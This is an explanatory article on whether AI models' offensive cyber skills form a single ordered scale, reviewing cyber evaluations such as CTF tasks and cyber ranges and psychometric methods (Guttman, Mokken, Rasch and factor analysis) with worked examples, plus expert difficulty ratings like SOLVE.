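# Do offensive cyber skills in AI models form a single ordered scale?

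## What a single scale of cyber skill would mean

Offensive cyber skills are the abilities a person or program needs to break into computer systems without permission. AI developers, government institutes and security companies test AI models for these skills because a model that can attack a network by itself could enable many more people to carry out such attacks. The tests range from short puzzles about one technique to simulated attacks on whole company networks, and the people who publish the results often summarize them as a level. The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, reports that models completed apprentice-level tasks in 2023 and started completing expert-level tasks, which typically require ten or more years of experience, in 2025.

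Safety rules rely on the idea that cyber skill comes in levels. A rule such as "once a model reaches this level, restrict its release" is based on the assumption that a model below that level lacks the skills above it. If different models acquire the skills in different orders, a model could rank low on the tests and still have the one ability the rule was meant to guard against. Whether the published results support the idea of levels therefore matters for safety rules as well as for statistics.

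### The stages of an attack

An attack on a computer network usually passes through several stages. The attackers gather information about the target, which is called reconnaissance. They look for a flaw in its software or configuration, exploit it to get into one machine, move from there to other machines on the network, and then do what they came for, such as copying confidential files or shutting down a service. The Cyber Kill Chain, developed by the defence company Lockheed Martin, is a well-known formal version with seven stages. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapted it to AI models in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*. They found that existing tests cover exploitation heavily but often miss other parts of an attack, including reconnaissance.

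The steps of an attack follow a looser order than the image of a chain suggests. The American non-profit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a catalogue that groups attackers' actions by purpose into "tactics". According to MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the tactics have no fixed order because attackers' aims change during an operation, and an operation may not include all of them.

A stage also differs from a skill. Irregular, a company that builds cyber tests for AI developers, separates a capability from the setting in which an attacker applies it. Its *Offensive Cyber Capabilities Analysis* gives the example of reconnaissance, where studying a target from outside before the attack is very different work from studying its network from inside after gaining a foothold. A model could be good at one and poor at the other, although both are called reconnaissance.

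Anthropic studied 832 accounts that it had banned for malicious cyber activity, covering the year to March 2026, and found that attackers used AI for all 14 ATT&CK tactics. This is evidence of what people try to do with models, but it doesn't establish the order in which models become good at those tactics.

### How evaluators test models

Most cyber tests of AI models take one of two forms. One is the capture-the-flag (CTF) task, in which the model must solve a self-contained security puzzle and prove it by retrieving a hidden string of text, the flag. Cybench, a widely used set, draws its puzzles from four human competitions and covers fields such as cryptography, web security and the analysis of unfamiliar programs. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) gave each model three chances to submit the right flag for each of 39 challenges and averaged the pass-or-fail results over three separate runs.

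The format is attractive because a program can check the answer. *AgentLSD* (2026) contrasts this with open-ended security work, where success may depend on judgement or partial findings, but acknowledges that flags are artificial and that someone has built each challenge to be a puzzle. A correct flag also does not always prove the skill being tested. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026) examined records of six models' runs and separated genuine solutions from shortcuts. The median genuine share was 62% on Cybench and 86% on another set, CTFTiny, so a "pass" can mean rather different things on different sets of tasks.

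A cyber range is a simulated computer network in which the model must link many steps into one attack. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a range called The Last Ones, a corporate network of about 20 machines. The attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI counts how many steps a model completes. Its ranges start after the attacker has gained access to the network, so they leave out the earlier stages of an attack. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the range, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the runner-up, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. AISI's later *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) covers a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards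 switched off, the two OpenAI models in the title solved it in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

Some developers report results on both short and long tasks. For example, the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) combines 40 challenges that isolate single skills with 10 long scenarios, all from Irregular. The same models can perform very differently on the two kinds. When Irregular published *The Next Generation of Cyber Evaluations*, recent models had mostly saturated the company's single-task tests, including the hard ones, but had solved none of its new scenarios. That gap could mean that the scenarios sit near the top of a single scale, or that they require a further ability that short tasks barely test, and the gap alone doesn't show which.

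Two features of the test set-up affect every score. The first is the harness, the software that lets a language model, which on its own only produces text, act on a computer. It gives the model instructions and tools, carries out the commands the model writes, returns the output and eventually stops the run. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives an example from software engineering, where Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on a benchmark under a standardised harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own product, Claude Code. The effect looks smaller in a comparison cited by *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), where five harnesses around one model differed by 4.9 points, whereas twelve models in one harness differed by 16.8. The choice of model seems to account for most of the distance between strong and weak systems, but a harness difference of five or ten points is enough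 to reverse the order of two close competitors.

The other feature is the token budget. Tokens are the short pieces of text that a model reads and writes, and evaluators cap their number to keep tests affordable and comparable. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the cap is 2.5 million tokens for each short task and up to 100 million for a range. Some results depend on the cap. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, models solved about 8% of the tasks only after the evaluators raised the budget from 10 million tokens to 50 million. A recorded failure therefore means only that the model failed with that harness and within that budget.

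### Three meanings of "ordered"

People who describe cyber skills as a ladder may be making any of three claims. The first is that the skills are used in order, with reconnaissance before exploitation and exploitation before movement through the network. The second is that tasks differ in difficulty, so that most models fail some tasks and few fail others. The third is that one underlying ability explains all the results, so that a single number for each model would predict, apart from chance, which tasks it passes. Talking about levels of cyber skill makes sense only if the third claim is true, and evidence for the first two does not establish it.

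A triathlon shows why. The race consists of a swim, a bicycle ride and a run, always in that order. Suppose that a club tries out ten members on each part separately, on different days, with these results:

| Number of members | Swim | Ride | Run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | pass | pass | pass |
| 4 | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 | pass | fail | fail |
| 2 | fail | fail | pass |

Eight members pass the swim, six the ride and four the run, so the parts have a clear order of difficulty as well as an order in time. But no single measure of fitness fits the two members in the bottom row, perhaps marathon runners who never learned to swim. Their fitness would have to be high enough for the run, the hardest part, and too low for the swim, the easiest. If one of them failed the swim only because of a cramp, a second trial would probably correct the result. If they fail it every time, the club is measuring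 two abilities.

Now suppose the club holds a race and removes anyone who fails the swim. The marathon runners fail it, so they score nothing. Everyone who completes the run has also completed the swim and the ride, so the results form a perfect ladder because of the race's rules. A cyber range can have the same effect wherever a later step depends on an earlier one. AISI reports that one model, GLM-5.2, reached step 11 of The Last Ones before stalling. We can't tell from its step count how it would have done at step 20 if it had been started there.

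Separate tasks avoid this problem, so their results are less tidy. Rodriguez and colleagues gave 50 challenges to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. It solved both trivial challenges, 4 of the 8 easy ones, 4 of the 28 medium ones and 1 of the 12 hard ones. The success rate fell at each level, as one would expect if the challenges had an order of difficulty. But the model also solved a hard challenge while failing four easy ones. That could be due to luck, a mislabeled challenge or a particular strength of this model, and one model's results aren't enough to determine which.

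AISI observes that AI struggles with some tasks that humans do quickly and easily completes others that humans find hard. The order of tasks from easy to hard might therefore be much the same across models but differ from the ratings human experts assigned. A scale would then exist, but the official labels would put the tasks in the wrong places on it.

### The response matrix and the possible answers

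Choosing between these possibilities requires the results for each task. *Data*, a textbook chapter on AI measurement from Stanford AIMS Lab, describes the standard format, a table called a response matrix. Each row is a tested system, each column is an item, and each cell holds one system's result on one item. An item is a single task, or a single step that the evaluators grade separately. The triathlon table is a small response matrix with identical rows grouped together. Averaging each column gives the item's difficulty, and averaging each row gives a score for ranking the systems. These averages don't show whether the systems fail on the items that a single scale would predict.

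When a test has the model act on a computer, each row of the table represents a model together with its harness, so any "ability" estimated from the row belongs partly to the harness. Many tables also have gaps, often because evaluators ran older models on an earlier set of tasks. These gaps are not random, since newer models tend to be more capable.

With a good matrix of model scores by task, formal tests can distinguish several possible answers, the simplest of which is a single scale. General benchmarks come close to this. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single statistical factor accounts for 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used tests. If cyber tasks followed the same pattern, one number would serve most purposes, but it would leave a quarter of the variation unexplained.

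Cyber skill could also form several related scales. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) reports that, across 134 models and eight safety benchmarks, one factor explains only 47% of the variation and three explain 77%. Two of the three factors have a correlation of 0.65, so models high on one tend to be high on the other, with many exceptions. Planning is the obvious candidate for a second scale in cyber. Irregular leaves it out of its list of cyber capabilities because it is not specific to the field, but acknowledges that weak planning commonly holds AI systems back. AISI also cautions that a model may stall on a cyber range because it has too little cyber skill or because it cannot keep a long plan going.

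There might also be one scale within each family of tasks but none across families. *The Disruptive Impact of Large Language Models on Capture the Flag Competitions* (2026) offers some support for this. In human competitions, AI took over cryptography puzzles first and was still taking over web puzzles in mid-2026. It took longest to make headway on puzzles about compiled programs, but then took them over fastest. The paper is a history of competitions, based partly on its authors' experience as players. It tracks AI models as a group, so it can't show whether individual models differ in which family they master first.

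Finally, there may be no stable order at all if the ranking of tasks or models shifts whenever evaluators change the harness or the budget. AISI found that newer models kept improving at budgets where older ones improved little. That widens some gaps between models but doesn't necessarily reverse any of them. The finding therefore doesn't prove that no order exists, but it is a reason to check the order under more than one set of conditions.

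Published work on cyber tasks often assumes that offensive skills form a single scale. *ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026), for example, calls the exploitation of software flaws "a ladder of acquiring progressive capabilities". The assumption is seldom tested, probably in part because data is scarce. Stanford AIMS Lab's collection has Cybench results for only 8 systems on 40 tasks, and with so few systems it is hard to tell a second ability from a handful of odd results.

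## How to test whether tasks form one ordered scale

Long before anyone tested AI models, sociologists and psychologists had tables of yes-or-no answers from questionnaires and exams. They wanted to know whether one number per person could replace the whole row, and they developed several tests for this, which differ mainly in how they treat exceptions. A small invented response matrix is enough to show how the tests work and where they disagree. Ten models attempt three tasks, with these results:

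| Number of models | Task A | Task B | Task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | pass | pass | pass |
| 1 | pass | fail | pass |
| 4 | pass | pass | fail |
| 2 | pass | fail | fail |
| 2 | fail | fail | fail |

Of ten models, eight pass A, five pass B and two pass C, so A is the easiest task and C the hardest. Nine of the ten fit that order exactly. The exception passes A and C but fails B, and the tests differ in how much weight they give it.

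### Guttman's cumulative scale

The sociologist Louis Guttman worked out the strictest test in the 1940s. In a Guttman scale, anyone who passes an item also passes every easier one. *MOOCs Meet Measurement Theory* (He, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2015) uses arithmetic as an example, where a person who can divide can also multiply, subtract, add and count. The total score then shows exactly which items a person passed, so someone who scores three can count, add and subtract, but cannot multiply or divide. Three pass-or-fail tasks allow eight combinations of results, and only four of them fit such a scale.

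Guttman wanted researchers to see the pattern for themselves. In a 1944 article quoted in *Simple Pictures are Guttman's Ideal*, he recommended routines that "require no knowledge of statistics" and a chart, the scalogram, with one row for each type of person. He gave a fuller account in a chapter of *Measurement and Prediction* (Stouffer, 1950), which grew out of research for the American War Department during the Second World War.

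Real answers rarely fit a scale perfectly, so the method also needs a measure of how close they come. The coefficient of reproducibility is one minus the number of errors divided by the number of cells in the table. It measures how well a person's total score predicts the separate answers, as He and colleagues explain, and by a convention that goes back to Guttman, 0.90 is high enough. The odd model in the example has a total of two, so it should pass A and B and fail C. Two of its 30 cells are therefore wrong, which gives a reproducibility of 0.93. Some analysts would count only one error, because changing a single cell would put the row back on the scale. That gives 0.97, so the three tasks qualify under either count.

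However, reproducibility is high for almost any set of tasks. Guessing the majority result for each task, without using the scale, would get 21 of the 30 cells right, or 0.70. CSUN's teaching sheet, *Example of a Guttman Scale Analysis*, therefore reports the share of these errors that the scale removes, which is 78% in the ten-model table. Kenny (1977), in *Estimating chance reproducibility in Guttman Scaling*, proposed comparing the coefficient with the value expected by chance, and one of his two baselines treats the tasks as unrelated. If A, B and C were unrelated but kept their pass rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, the average reproducibility would still be 0.87, so 0.93 is unimpressive by comparison. The coefficient also rises when a test includes tasks that can't produce errors. Adding three tasks that every model passes and three that none passes would raise it to 0.98 without adding any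 evidence about the order of B and C.

### Mokken's comparison with chance

Robert Mokken's method, published in 1971, measures how well items form an ordered scale compared with chance. It uses a coefficient that Jane Loevinger introduced in the 1940s. *Mokken Scale Analysis* (Van Schuur, 2003) sets out the calculation. For each pair of items, the order violations are the models that pass the harder item and fail the easier one. The number of violations expected if the items were unrelated is the number of models that pass the harder item times the number that fail the easier one, divided by the total number of models. The scalability coefficient, H, is one minus the ratio of observed to expected violations.

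| Pair | Expected violations | Observed violations | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 5 × 2 / 10 = 1.0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| A and C | 2 × 2 / 10 = 0.4 | 0 | 1.00 |
| B and C | 2 × 5 / 10 = 1.0 | 1 | 0.00 |
| All pairs | 2.4 | 1 | 0.58 |

*A tutorial on how to do a Mokken scale analysis* (Sijtsma and van der Ark, 2017) repeats Mokken's convention that a scale is weak from an H of 0.3, medium from 0.4 and strong from 0.5. The three tasks form a strong scale by this convention, but they fail two other requirements Mokken set, that H be above zero for every pair of items and above 0.30 for every single item. The two pairs that include task C have 1.4 expected violations in total and one observed, so C's own H is 1 - 1/1.4, or 0.29. The pair B and C has an H of exactly zero, because one of the two models that pass C also passes B, which is the same proportion as among all ten models. Among these models,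 then, passing C does not predict passing B. The overall H is high only because no model passed B or C while failing the easy task A.

Ten models are also too few for the overall H to mean much. Randomly assigning eight passes on A, five on B and two on C would produce at most one violation, and so an H of 0.58 or more, about one time in five. Changing a single result can also move H substantially. If the odd model failed C on a second attempt, H would rise to 1. If instead the model that passed everything failed B on a second attempt, H would drop to 0.17, well below the minimum for a weak scale.

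Mokken's method includes a search procedure that starts with the best pair of items, adds others one at a time as long as they fit, and leaves out the rest. This suits someone writing a questionnaire, who can replace a bad question. It is riskier for someone studying how cyber skills are related, because the tasks that don't fit are part of the evidence. He et al. showed how large the effect of selection can be with an algorithm that picks topics from the discussion forums of online courses so that students' participation forms a Guttman scale. It raised reproducibility from 0.60 to nearly 1 on the same posts, only by changing the choice of topics. Benchmark designers could get an ordered scale of cyber tasks in the same way by dropping tasks like C.

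### The conditions behind the coefficient

Guttman's scale is deterministic, so a model always passes a task if it has enough ability and always fails if it doesn't. Mokken's version is probabilistic, so an able model can occasionally fail an easy task. Each task has a response curve, which gives the chance of passing it at each level of ability. The method assumes that there is one underlying ability, that no curve falls as ability rises, and that results are locally independent. Local independence means that among models of equal ability, passing one task makes passing another neither more nor less likely. If all three assumptions hold, a model's total score is a sound basis for ranking it.

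A stronger version of the method also requires that the curves do not cross, so that the order of the tasks from easy to hard is the same at every level of ability. Sijtsma and van der Ark explain that without this condition, a higher score means only that a model is likely to pass more tasks, and we can't tell which ones. If the condition holds, we can expect the higher-scoring model to pass the tasks that a lower-scoring model passes and some harder ones as well. People who speak of levels of cyber skill are assuming that it holds, whether or not they have checked.

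A high H does not confirm any of these conditions. Sijtsma and van der Ark point out that sets of items with crossing curves can have the same H as sets without them. Their worked example shows how items that measure two different things can be grouped into one scale. In it, 541 heart patients answered a 14-item personality questionnaire, with seven items about gloominess and irritability and seven about shyness with other people. All 14 items together had an H of 0.36, high enough for a weak scale, but two pairs of items had negative coefficients, which rules out a scale. The search procedure put 13 of the 14 items into a single scale at every minimum up to 0.30, the usual setting, and separated the two sets only when the minimum reached 0.40. Separately, the two sets had H values of 0.55 and 0.52. In the strictest check for a fixed order, only four of the 14 items showed no sign of a violation.

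For this reason they recommend running the search at twelve different minimums and separately checking the shape of the curves, local independence and the order of items. Few researchers do this. Of the 91 recent articles that Sijtsma and van der Ark examined, 97% reported H, but 32% reported checking that the curves rise and 22% that the items keep the same order.

H also depends on factors largely unrelated to the tasks' response curves. *The Mokken scale*, a critical discussion of the method, makes this objection about the choice of items, but the choice of models matters at least as much. If we add five old models that fail all three tasks and five new ones that pass all three to the example, H rises from 0.58 to 0.89, and H for the pair B and C rises from 0 to 0.71, although the original ten models' results are unchanged. Linacre similarly notes in *Guttman Coefficients and Rasch Data*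 that when a coefficient compares errors with the number expected, reaching its usual benchmark implies a wide sample.

The rise is partly real, because if old models fail all three tasks and new ones pass them all, there has been a general improvement. But most of the evidence then comes from models that either fail both B and C or pass both, and these models don't test the order of the two tasks. A study that covers several years of rapid progress will tend to find a strong scale even if the models of any one year differ in which hard task they can do. Calculating H again for models of similar overall strength would be more informative, if there are enough of them.

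### Rasch, two-parameter and multidimensional models

Mokken's method makes no claim about the exact shape of the curves. Item response theory in its more common form does, and in return it gives each model and each task a position on a numerical scale. The simplest version is that of the Danish statistician Georg Rasch, from 1960. If θ is a model's ability and b is a task's difficulty, then

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(θ - b)))

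A model whose ability equals the task's difficulty passes half the time. A model one unit above that passes 73% of the time, and a model two units above passes 88%. All the curves have the same shape and differ only in their position on the scale, so they never cross. Van Schuur shows that if the curves were made ever steeper, they would turn into steps from 0% to 100%, giving Guttman's scale.

If the Rasch formula holds, knowing which tasks a model passed reveals nothing more about its ability than knowing how many it passed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Models*, another chapter of the textbook on AI measurement, says a plain average score is justified only when this is true, because the average discards which tasks the model passed.

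The two-parameter logistic model lets the curves differ in steepness. It adds a number a for each task, called its discrimination:

P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(-a(θ - b)))

Suppose task D has discrimination a = 0.5 and difficulty b = 0, and task E has a = 2 and b = 1. A model with ability 0 passes D 50% of the time and E 12% of the time, so it finds E much harder. A model with ability 2 passes D 73% of the time and E 88% of the time, so it finds E easier. Both pass rates depend on a single ability and rise with it, but the order of difficulty changes from one model to the other. A set of tasks can therefore be unidimensional without forming a single ordered scale.

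The choice of formula also affects how AI systems rank. *Position* (2025), a paper on the theories of capability behind AI evaluations, points out that under the two-parameter model, two systems with the same number of passes can receive different ability estimates if the items they fail differ in discrimination.

If one ability is not enough, the formula can include several. With two abilities, θ₁ and θ₂, it becomes

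P(pass) = 1 / (1 + exp(-(a₁θ₁ + a₂θ₂ - d)))

where a₁ and a₂ say how much the task draws on each ability and d sets its difficulty. Suppose that θ₁ is skill at exploiting software flaws and θ₂ is skill at keeping a long plan going. On a task that depends only on the first, a good exploiter with weak planning will beat a good planner who is weak at exploitation. On a task that depends only on the second, the ranking reverses, and no single number per model can reproduce both results.

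Because this formula adds the abilities together, a surplus of one can make up for a shortage of the other. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) gives the example of recognising a person, where knowing the voice may make up for not seeing the face well. This kind of compensation seems less plausible in a long attack, where a model that loses track of its plan may fail however well it can exploit a flaw. Other versions of the formula multiply the chances, so a model with a 90% chance of managing the technical part and a 20% chance of keeping to its plan would succeed 18% of the time. A two-ability formula of the wrong kind can fit the results badly even if there are two abilities.

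### Luck, crossing curves and falling curves

Results can look out of order for several reasons. An order violation occurs when a model fails an easier task but passes a harder one, and it may be pure luck. A model that passes B 70% of the time and C 30% of the time will fail B and pass C in 9% of single attempts. Ten such models would produce about one violation on average, even though C is harder for every model. Counting violations separately for each model can identify unusual models, an approach psychometricians call person fit.

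Two tasks' curves cross when weaker models do better on one task and stronger models do better on the other, as with D and E in the two-parameter example. This can happen without any model losing ability. One can test for crossing by splitting the models into groups by their scores on the other tasks and checking whether the order of the two tasks is the same in each group. In the ten-model table, B has at least as many passes as C both among the models that pass A and among those that fail it, so there is no sign of crossing.

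A response is non-monotonic when models become less likely to pass a single task as their overall ability rises. This is a more serious problem for a scale, because a higher score would then indicate less of the skill that the task tests. It could happen, for example, if more capable models refused the task more often.

Van Schuur tests an item for a falling curve by grouping respondents by their total on all the other items and checking whether the share of positive answers to that item ever drops as the total rises. His data come from 1,019 Dutch people who answered nine questions about religious belief. Among those who said yes to none of the other eight questions, 7% believed in reincarnation. The share rose with each group, reached 98% in the second highest, and then fell to 93% in the highest. The drop is barely statistically significant at the 5% level, and van Schuur says a researcher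 might remove the question because of it or might reasonably judge the drop too small to matter.

Task C appears to fail the same test in the ten-model example. One of the three models that pass exactly one of the other two tasks also passes C (33%), compared with one of the five that pass both (20%). The share falls, but each percentage depends on a single pass. Van Schuur required at least 100 people per group before interpreting a drop. No published cyber evaluation covers nearly that many models, so a claim that a cyber skill declines with general ability would need repeated runs of the models concerned to support it.

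### Factor analysis and the problem of difficulty

The methods so far mostly start by assuming one ability and look for exceptions. Factor analysis uses the correlations between tasks to estimate how many underlying abilities, or factors, would account for them. Each factor has an eigenvalue, which measures how much of the variation in task scores it explains. A factor with an eigenvalue of 3 explains as much variation as three tasks contribute.

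Some factors appear by chance in any finite table, and parallel analysis discounts them. The analyst generates many random tables with the same number of models and tasks but no real connections between the tasks, calculates their eigenvalues, and keeps only the factors in the real data whose eigenvalues are larger than their random counterparts. Unlike Mokken's coefficient, this method estimates the number of abilities and shows which tasks belong together. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) recommends the version of factor analysis designed for test items to check whether a benchmark measures the intended capability or something else, such as question formatting or the presence of its answers in training data.

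However, the usual form of factor analysis can indicate two abilities where there is only one. Van Schuur constructed a table of 100 people and six kinds of political participation that form a perfect Guttman scale, meaning that everyone who does a rarer activity also does all the more common ones. About half the people vote in each of three kinds of election, and 10% or fewer take part in each of three party activities, such as attending meetings. A component analysis, which is closely related to factor analysis, produced two large components, with eigenvalues of 3.36 and 1.71. One contained the three common activities and the other the three rare ones.

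This happens because the ordinary correlation between two items has to be low when half the people pass one and 2% pass the other, even if everyone who passes the rare item also passes the common one. Items with similar pass rates can correlate much more strongly, so they cluster. Parallel analysis does not catch the mistake, since unrelated items in a table of that size would rarely produce a second eigenvalue near 1.71. Cyber results are especially prone to this mistake because most current models pass many short tasks, but few models complete long attacks. An ordinary factor analysis could separate the two kinds of task because of their difficulty alone, and an analyst might then name the second factor "planning".

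A common remedy is the tetrachoric correlation, which treats pass and fail as falling above or below a cut-off on an underlying ability, and estimates how closely the abilities behind two tasks are related. In a perfect Guttman scale, every such correlation is 1 and the false second factor disappears. But the estimate relies on strong assumptions about how the abilities are distributed, and it becomes unstable when one cell in a pair's table is empty. Empty cells are common with ten models, and two of the three pairs in the worked example have one.

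### Why AI results strain these tests

The designers of these tests had hundreds or thousands of respondents who answered separately, and questions on which those respondents differed. Evaluations of AI models differ from this in several ways. One is that they include tasks that every model passes or every model fails. Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, distinguish a test on which the best two or three models score around 95% from one on which most models score above 90%. The first can still separate weak models from strong ones, but the second is of little use. At the other extreme, their own set of logic problems contains tasks that no current model solves.

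A task that all the models pass, or all fail, doesn't affect H, because it can't be part of an order violation. The Rasch model also can't produce a finite estimate of its difficulty from the data alone. Software will still report a number if the analyst supplies a prior assumption about plausible difficulties, but that number mostly reflects the assumption. This matters for dangerous capabilities because the most important tasks may be the ones no model has yet passed, and their place in the order is unknown until some model passes them.

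Linked steps create the opposite problem by making the scale look perfect. As in the triathlon race, no model can complete a later step without completing the earlier ones, so H is 1 whatever skills the steps require. *On the Structure of Ordered Latent Trait Models* (Tutz, 2019) describes how to model the chance of completing each step among those who have reached it, without restricting which step is harder. Suppose that 30% of models pass the first step of an attack and 90% of those pass the second. The published table would show pass rates of 30% and 27%, so the second step would look slightly harder, even though nearly all the models that reached it succeeded.

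Local independence can also fail without such strict linking. The Stanford chapter mentions items that share a reading passage or a prompt template. Two cyber tasks built on the same software would have the same problem, because a model that knows that software well would do better on both. The chapter suggests checking what the fitted formula leaves unexplained. If models of equal estimated ability still tend to pass both tasks or fail both, the tasks share something that the single ability doesn't capture.

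Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, tested how much the number of models matters. They took realistic task properties and ability distributions from six widely used benchmarks for language models and generated artificial response matrices under three common IRT models. They therefore knew the true values, which they tried to recover with four estimation methods from recent benchmark studies. These were marginal maximum likelihood, the classical approach in educational testing; Markov chain Monte Carlo, which draws many random samples of plausible values; variational inference, a faster approximation; and a neural network. *Laplace-PSN-IRT* (2026) describes the network as estimating an ability for each model and, for each task, a difficulty, a discrimination, a rate of lucky guesses and an upper limit on success.

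Jiang and colleagues ran 18,000 simulated conditions. The classical methods could become unworkable on large benchmarks. The methods that still worked at that size gave unreliable results about individual tasks and model rankings when there were few models or when their abilities did not follow a bell curve. The abilities of AI models often don't, since models tend to cluster around a few generations and developers. These failures occurred even though the simulated data came from IRT models, so a formula of the right general type did describe the data. With real cyber results, the formula may also be wrong. Real cyber datasets, such as Stanford's Cybench collection, are also more likely to have too few models than too many tasks.

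A small number of models is sometimes enough to estimate how difficult tasks are. In *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) estimated the difficulty of tasks in 25 benchmarks, using 12 models for the non-agentic ones. They chose models with a wide range of ability, ran each one up to 32 times per task, and fitted the simplest formula, with one difficulty per task. Leaving out one model at a time changed the results little, and they concluded that 12 models were sufficient for stable estimates. A few models of widely varying ability can show roughly which tasks are easy and which are hard, but estimating a separate steepness for each task, or detecting a second ability, is much harder with the same data.

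The models are also related to one another. Several may come from one developer, share training data or be successive versions of the same system, so results from ten models contain less information than results from ten unrelated test-takers. *Joint Estimation of Abilities and Item Parameters for Large Language Models* (Takayama and Shimizu, 2026) calculates the uncertainty of its task estimates by assuming that different models are independent, and warns that related models can violate this assumption.

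They also warn against treating repeated runs as extra respondents. Running the same model again reduces the noise in its results but does not add an independent respondent. If someone copied each row of the ten-model table ten times and called the result 100 respondents, H would stay at 0.58. But randomly reassigning the passes would almost never produce so high a value, so the scale would appear to have overwhelming support.

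Evaluators can directly measure how likely an AI model is to succeed at a task by running the task many times. Human test-takers remember questions, so examiners usually get only one clean answer from each person and have to assume how likely that person was to get it right. According to the Stanford chapter, repeated runs therefore allow evaluators to test some conditions for a single scale that psychologists could only assume for people. One such condition is that the models rank in the same order on every task.

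In the ten-model example, evaluators could run the odd model ten times each on B and C. If its true pass rates were 70% on B and 30% on C, it would pass C more often than B in only about 2% of such tests, compared with 9% if it tried each task once. If it failed B every time and passed C every time, luck would not be a reasonable explanation. Evaluators would then have to run the other nine models the same way to find out whether this one has an unusual skill or whether B and C have no order shared across models.

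## Scales drawn up by experts

One way to order cyber tasks is to ask experts how hard each one is. Many published levels of cyber skill come from such judgements. Irregular, which works with OpenAI, Anthropic and governments according to Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026), rates its tasks before any model attempts them. AISI sorts its tasks by the human expertise they require. Such a rating is a prediction about the order of the tasks, which model results can confirm or contradict.

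### How SOLVE rates a task

Irregular's scoring system, SOLVE, covers tasks in which the solver must find a flaw in a program and write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of it. In *Introducing SOLVE*, the company explains that it wants to be able to say that an AI consistently solves level 3 challenges, struggles at level 5 and cannot solve level 7. This comes close to describing a cumulative scale. Such a statement assumes that "level 3" means much the same for every model, whatever skills a particular level 3 task requires.

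There were already two ways to measure difficulty. One is to hold a competition and record how many teams solve each puzzle or, as Cybench does, how long the first solution takes. But every new puzzle then needs a new competition, teams choose which puzzles to try first, and some competitions attract stronger teams than others. The other is to have each puzzle's author assign it points, up to 500 in NYU CTF Bench, but one author's 300 points may not match another's. SOLVE also relies on judgement, but every judge answers the same questions and a fixed formula combines the answers.

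The judge, who must already know the solution, scores four components from 0 to 10: how hard the code is to understand, how hard the flaw is to find, how hard a working exploit is to write, and how much specialist knowledge the task needs. A "smooth maximum" formula combines these into a total close to the highest of the four, so a task with simple code and an obvious flaw still counts as hard if the exploit is very difficult to write. A newcomer to security research should be able to solve tasks that score below 4. Scores from 4 to 6.9 call for an experienced researcher, scores from 7 to 8.9 for an expert, and anything higher for someone at the top of the profession.

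Irregular compared SOLVE scores with results from DownUnderCTF 2023, an Australian competition in which 1,424 teams solved at least one puzzle. Across 16 puzzles, the scores explained 83% of the variation in how many teams solved each puzzle and 72% of the variation in the time to the first solution, both on logarithmic scales. That is impressive, since the two human measures explain only 88% of the variation in each other. However, the 16 puzzles covered a wide range of difficulty, which makes any sensible rating look good, and Irregular considers the score only about as good a predictor as the puzzle authors' difficulty labels.

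SOLVE seems to predict difficulty for people fairly well. But the comparison doesn't show which teams solved which puzzles, so, as in the triathlon example, it can't establish a single scale even for people.

### From single tasks to whole attacks

An attack takes more than finding and exploiting flaws. Irregular's *Introducing SOLVE+* adds four capabilities to the original two: reconnaissance, operational security (staying hidden from defenders), social engineering (manipulating people into giving information or access), and planning. Irregular argues that evaluators should score these capabilities separately because each can improve independently of the others. This is close to a claim that cyber skill has several dimensions, but Irregular based the list on a review of real attacks and existing frameworks, not on an analysis of model results.

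Experts can also divide capabilities differently. Irregular's older taxonomy grouped social engineering with vulnerability research, counted malware development as a separate capability and left out planning. SOLVE+ reverses all three decisions. Irregular chose the new list partly for being practical to use, and considered splitting reconnaissance into three. Irregular also acknowledges that a model's skill may be uneven even within one of the list's 21 sub-capabilities.

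To rate a scenario, evaluators divide the attack into steps and score each step on every capability except planning, which gets one score for the whole attack. They then combine the scores:

Scenario score = P/5 + ln(exp(s₁) + exp(s₂) + ... + exp(sₙ) - (n - 1))

Here s₁ to sₙ are the scores of the n steps and P is the planning score. The same logarithmic formula combines the capabilities within each step. In effect, each extra point counts as making a task about 2.7 times as difficult, and the formula adds up the difficulties and converts the sum back into points. The hardest part contributes most to the score, so a step with 3.0 for exploit development and 1.9 for operational security comes out at 3.2. But many modest parts still add up, so ten steps of 3.0 come to 5.3 before planning is included.

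Irregular's worked example is a ten-step scenario from MITRE that imitates a Russian espionage group. The hardest step scores 3.4, so a newcomer could in principle complete any single step. The whole scenario scores 5.4, which calls for an experienced researcher. Planning accounts for about 0.8 of the two-point difference, and adding up the steps accounts for the rest.

Irregular calls the total "coarse by design" and reports each step's score alongside it. In an earlier notice with the same title, it warned that the single score "may be misleading" and recommended looking at the separate capabilities.

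### Levels of expertise and costs to the attacker

AISI uses a simpler scheme with four levels, from technical non-expert and apprentice up to expert. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that the collection contains 95 narrow tasks. AISI plots each model's average success rate at each level. The labels are easy to understand, and they suggest what kind of person a model might replace. But two models that each pass half of the apprentice tasks would appear at the same point on the chart even if they passed none of the same tasks.

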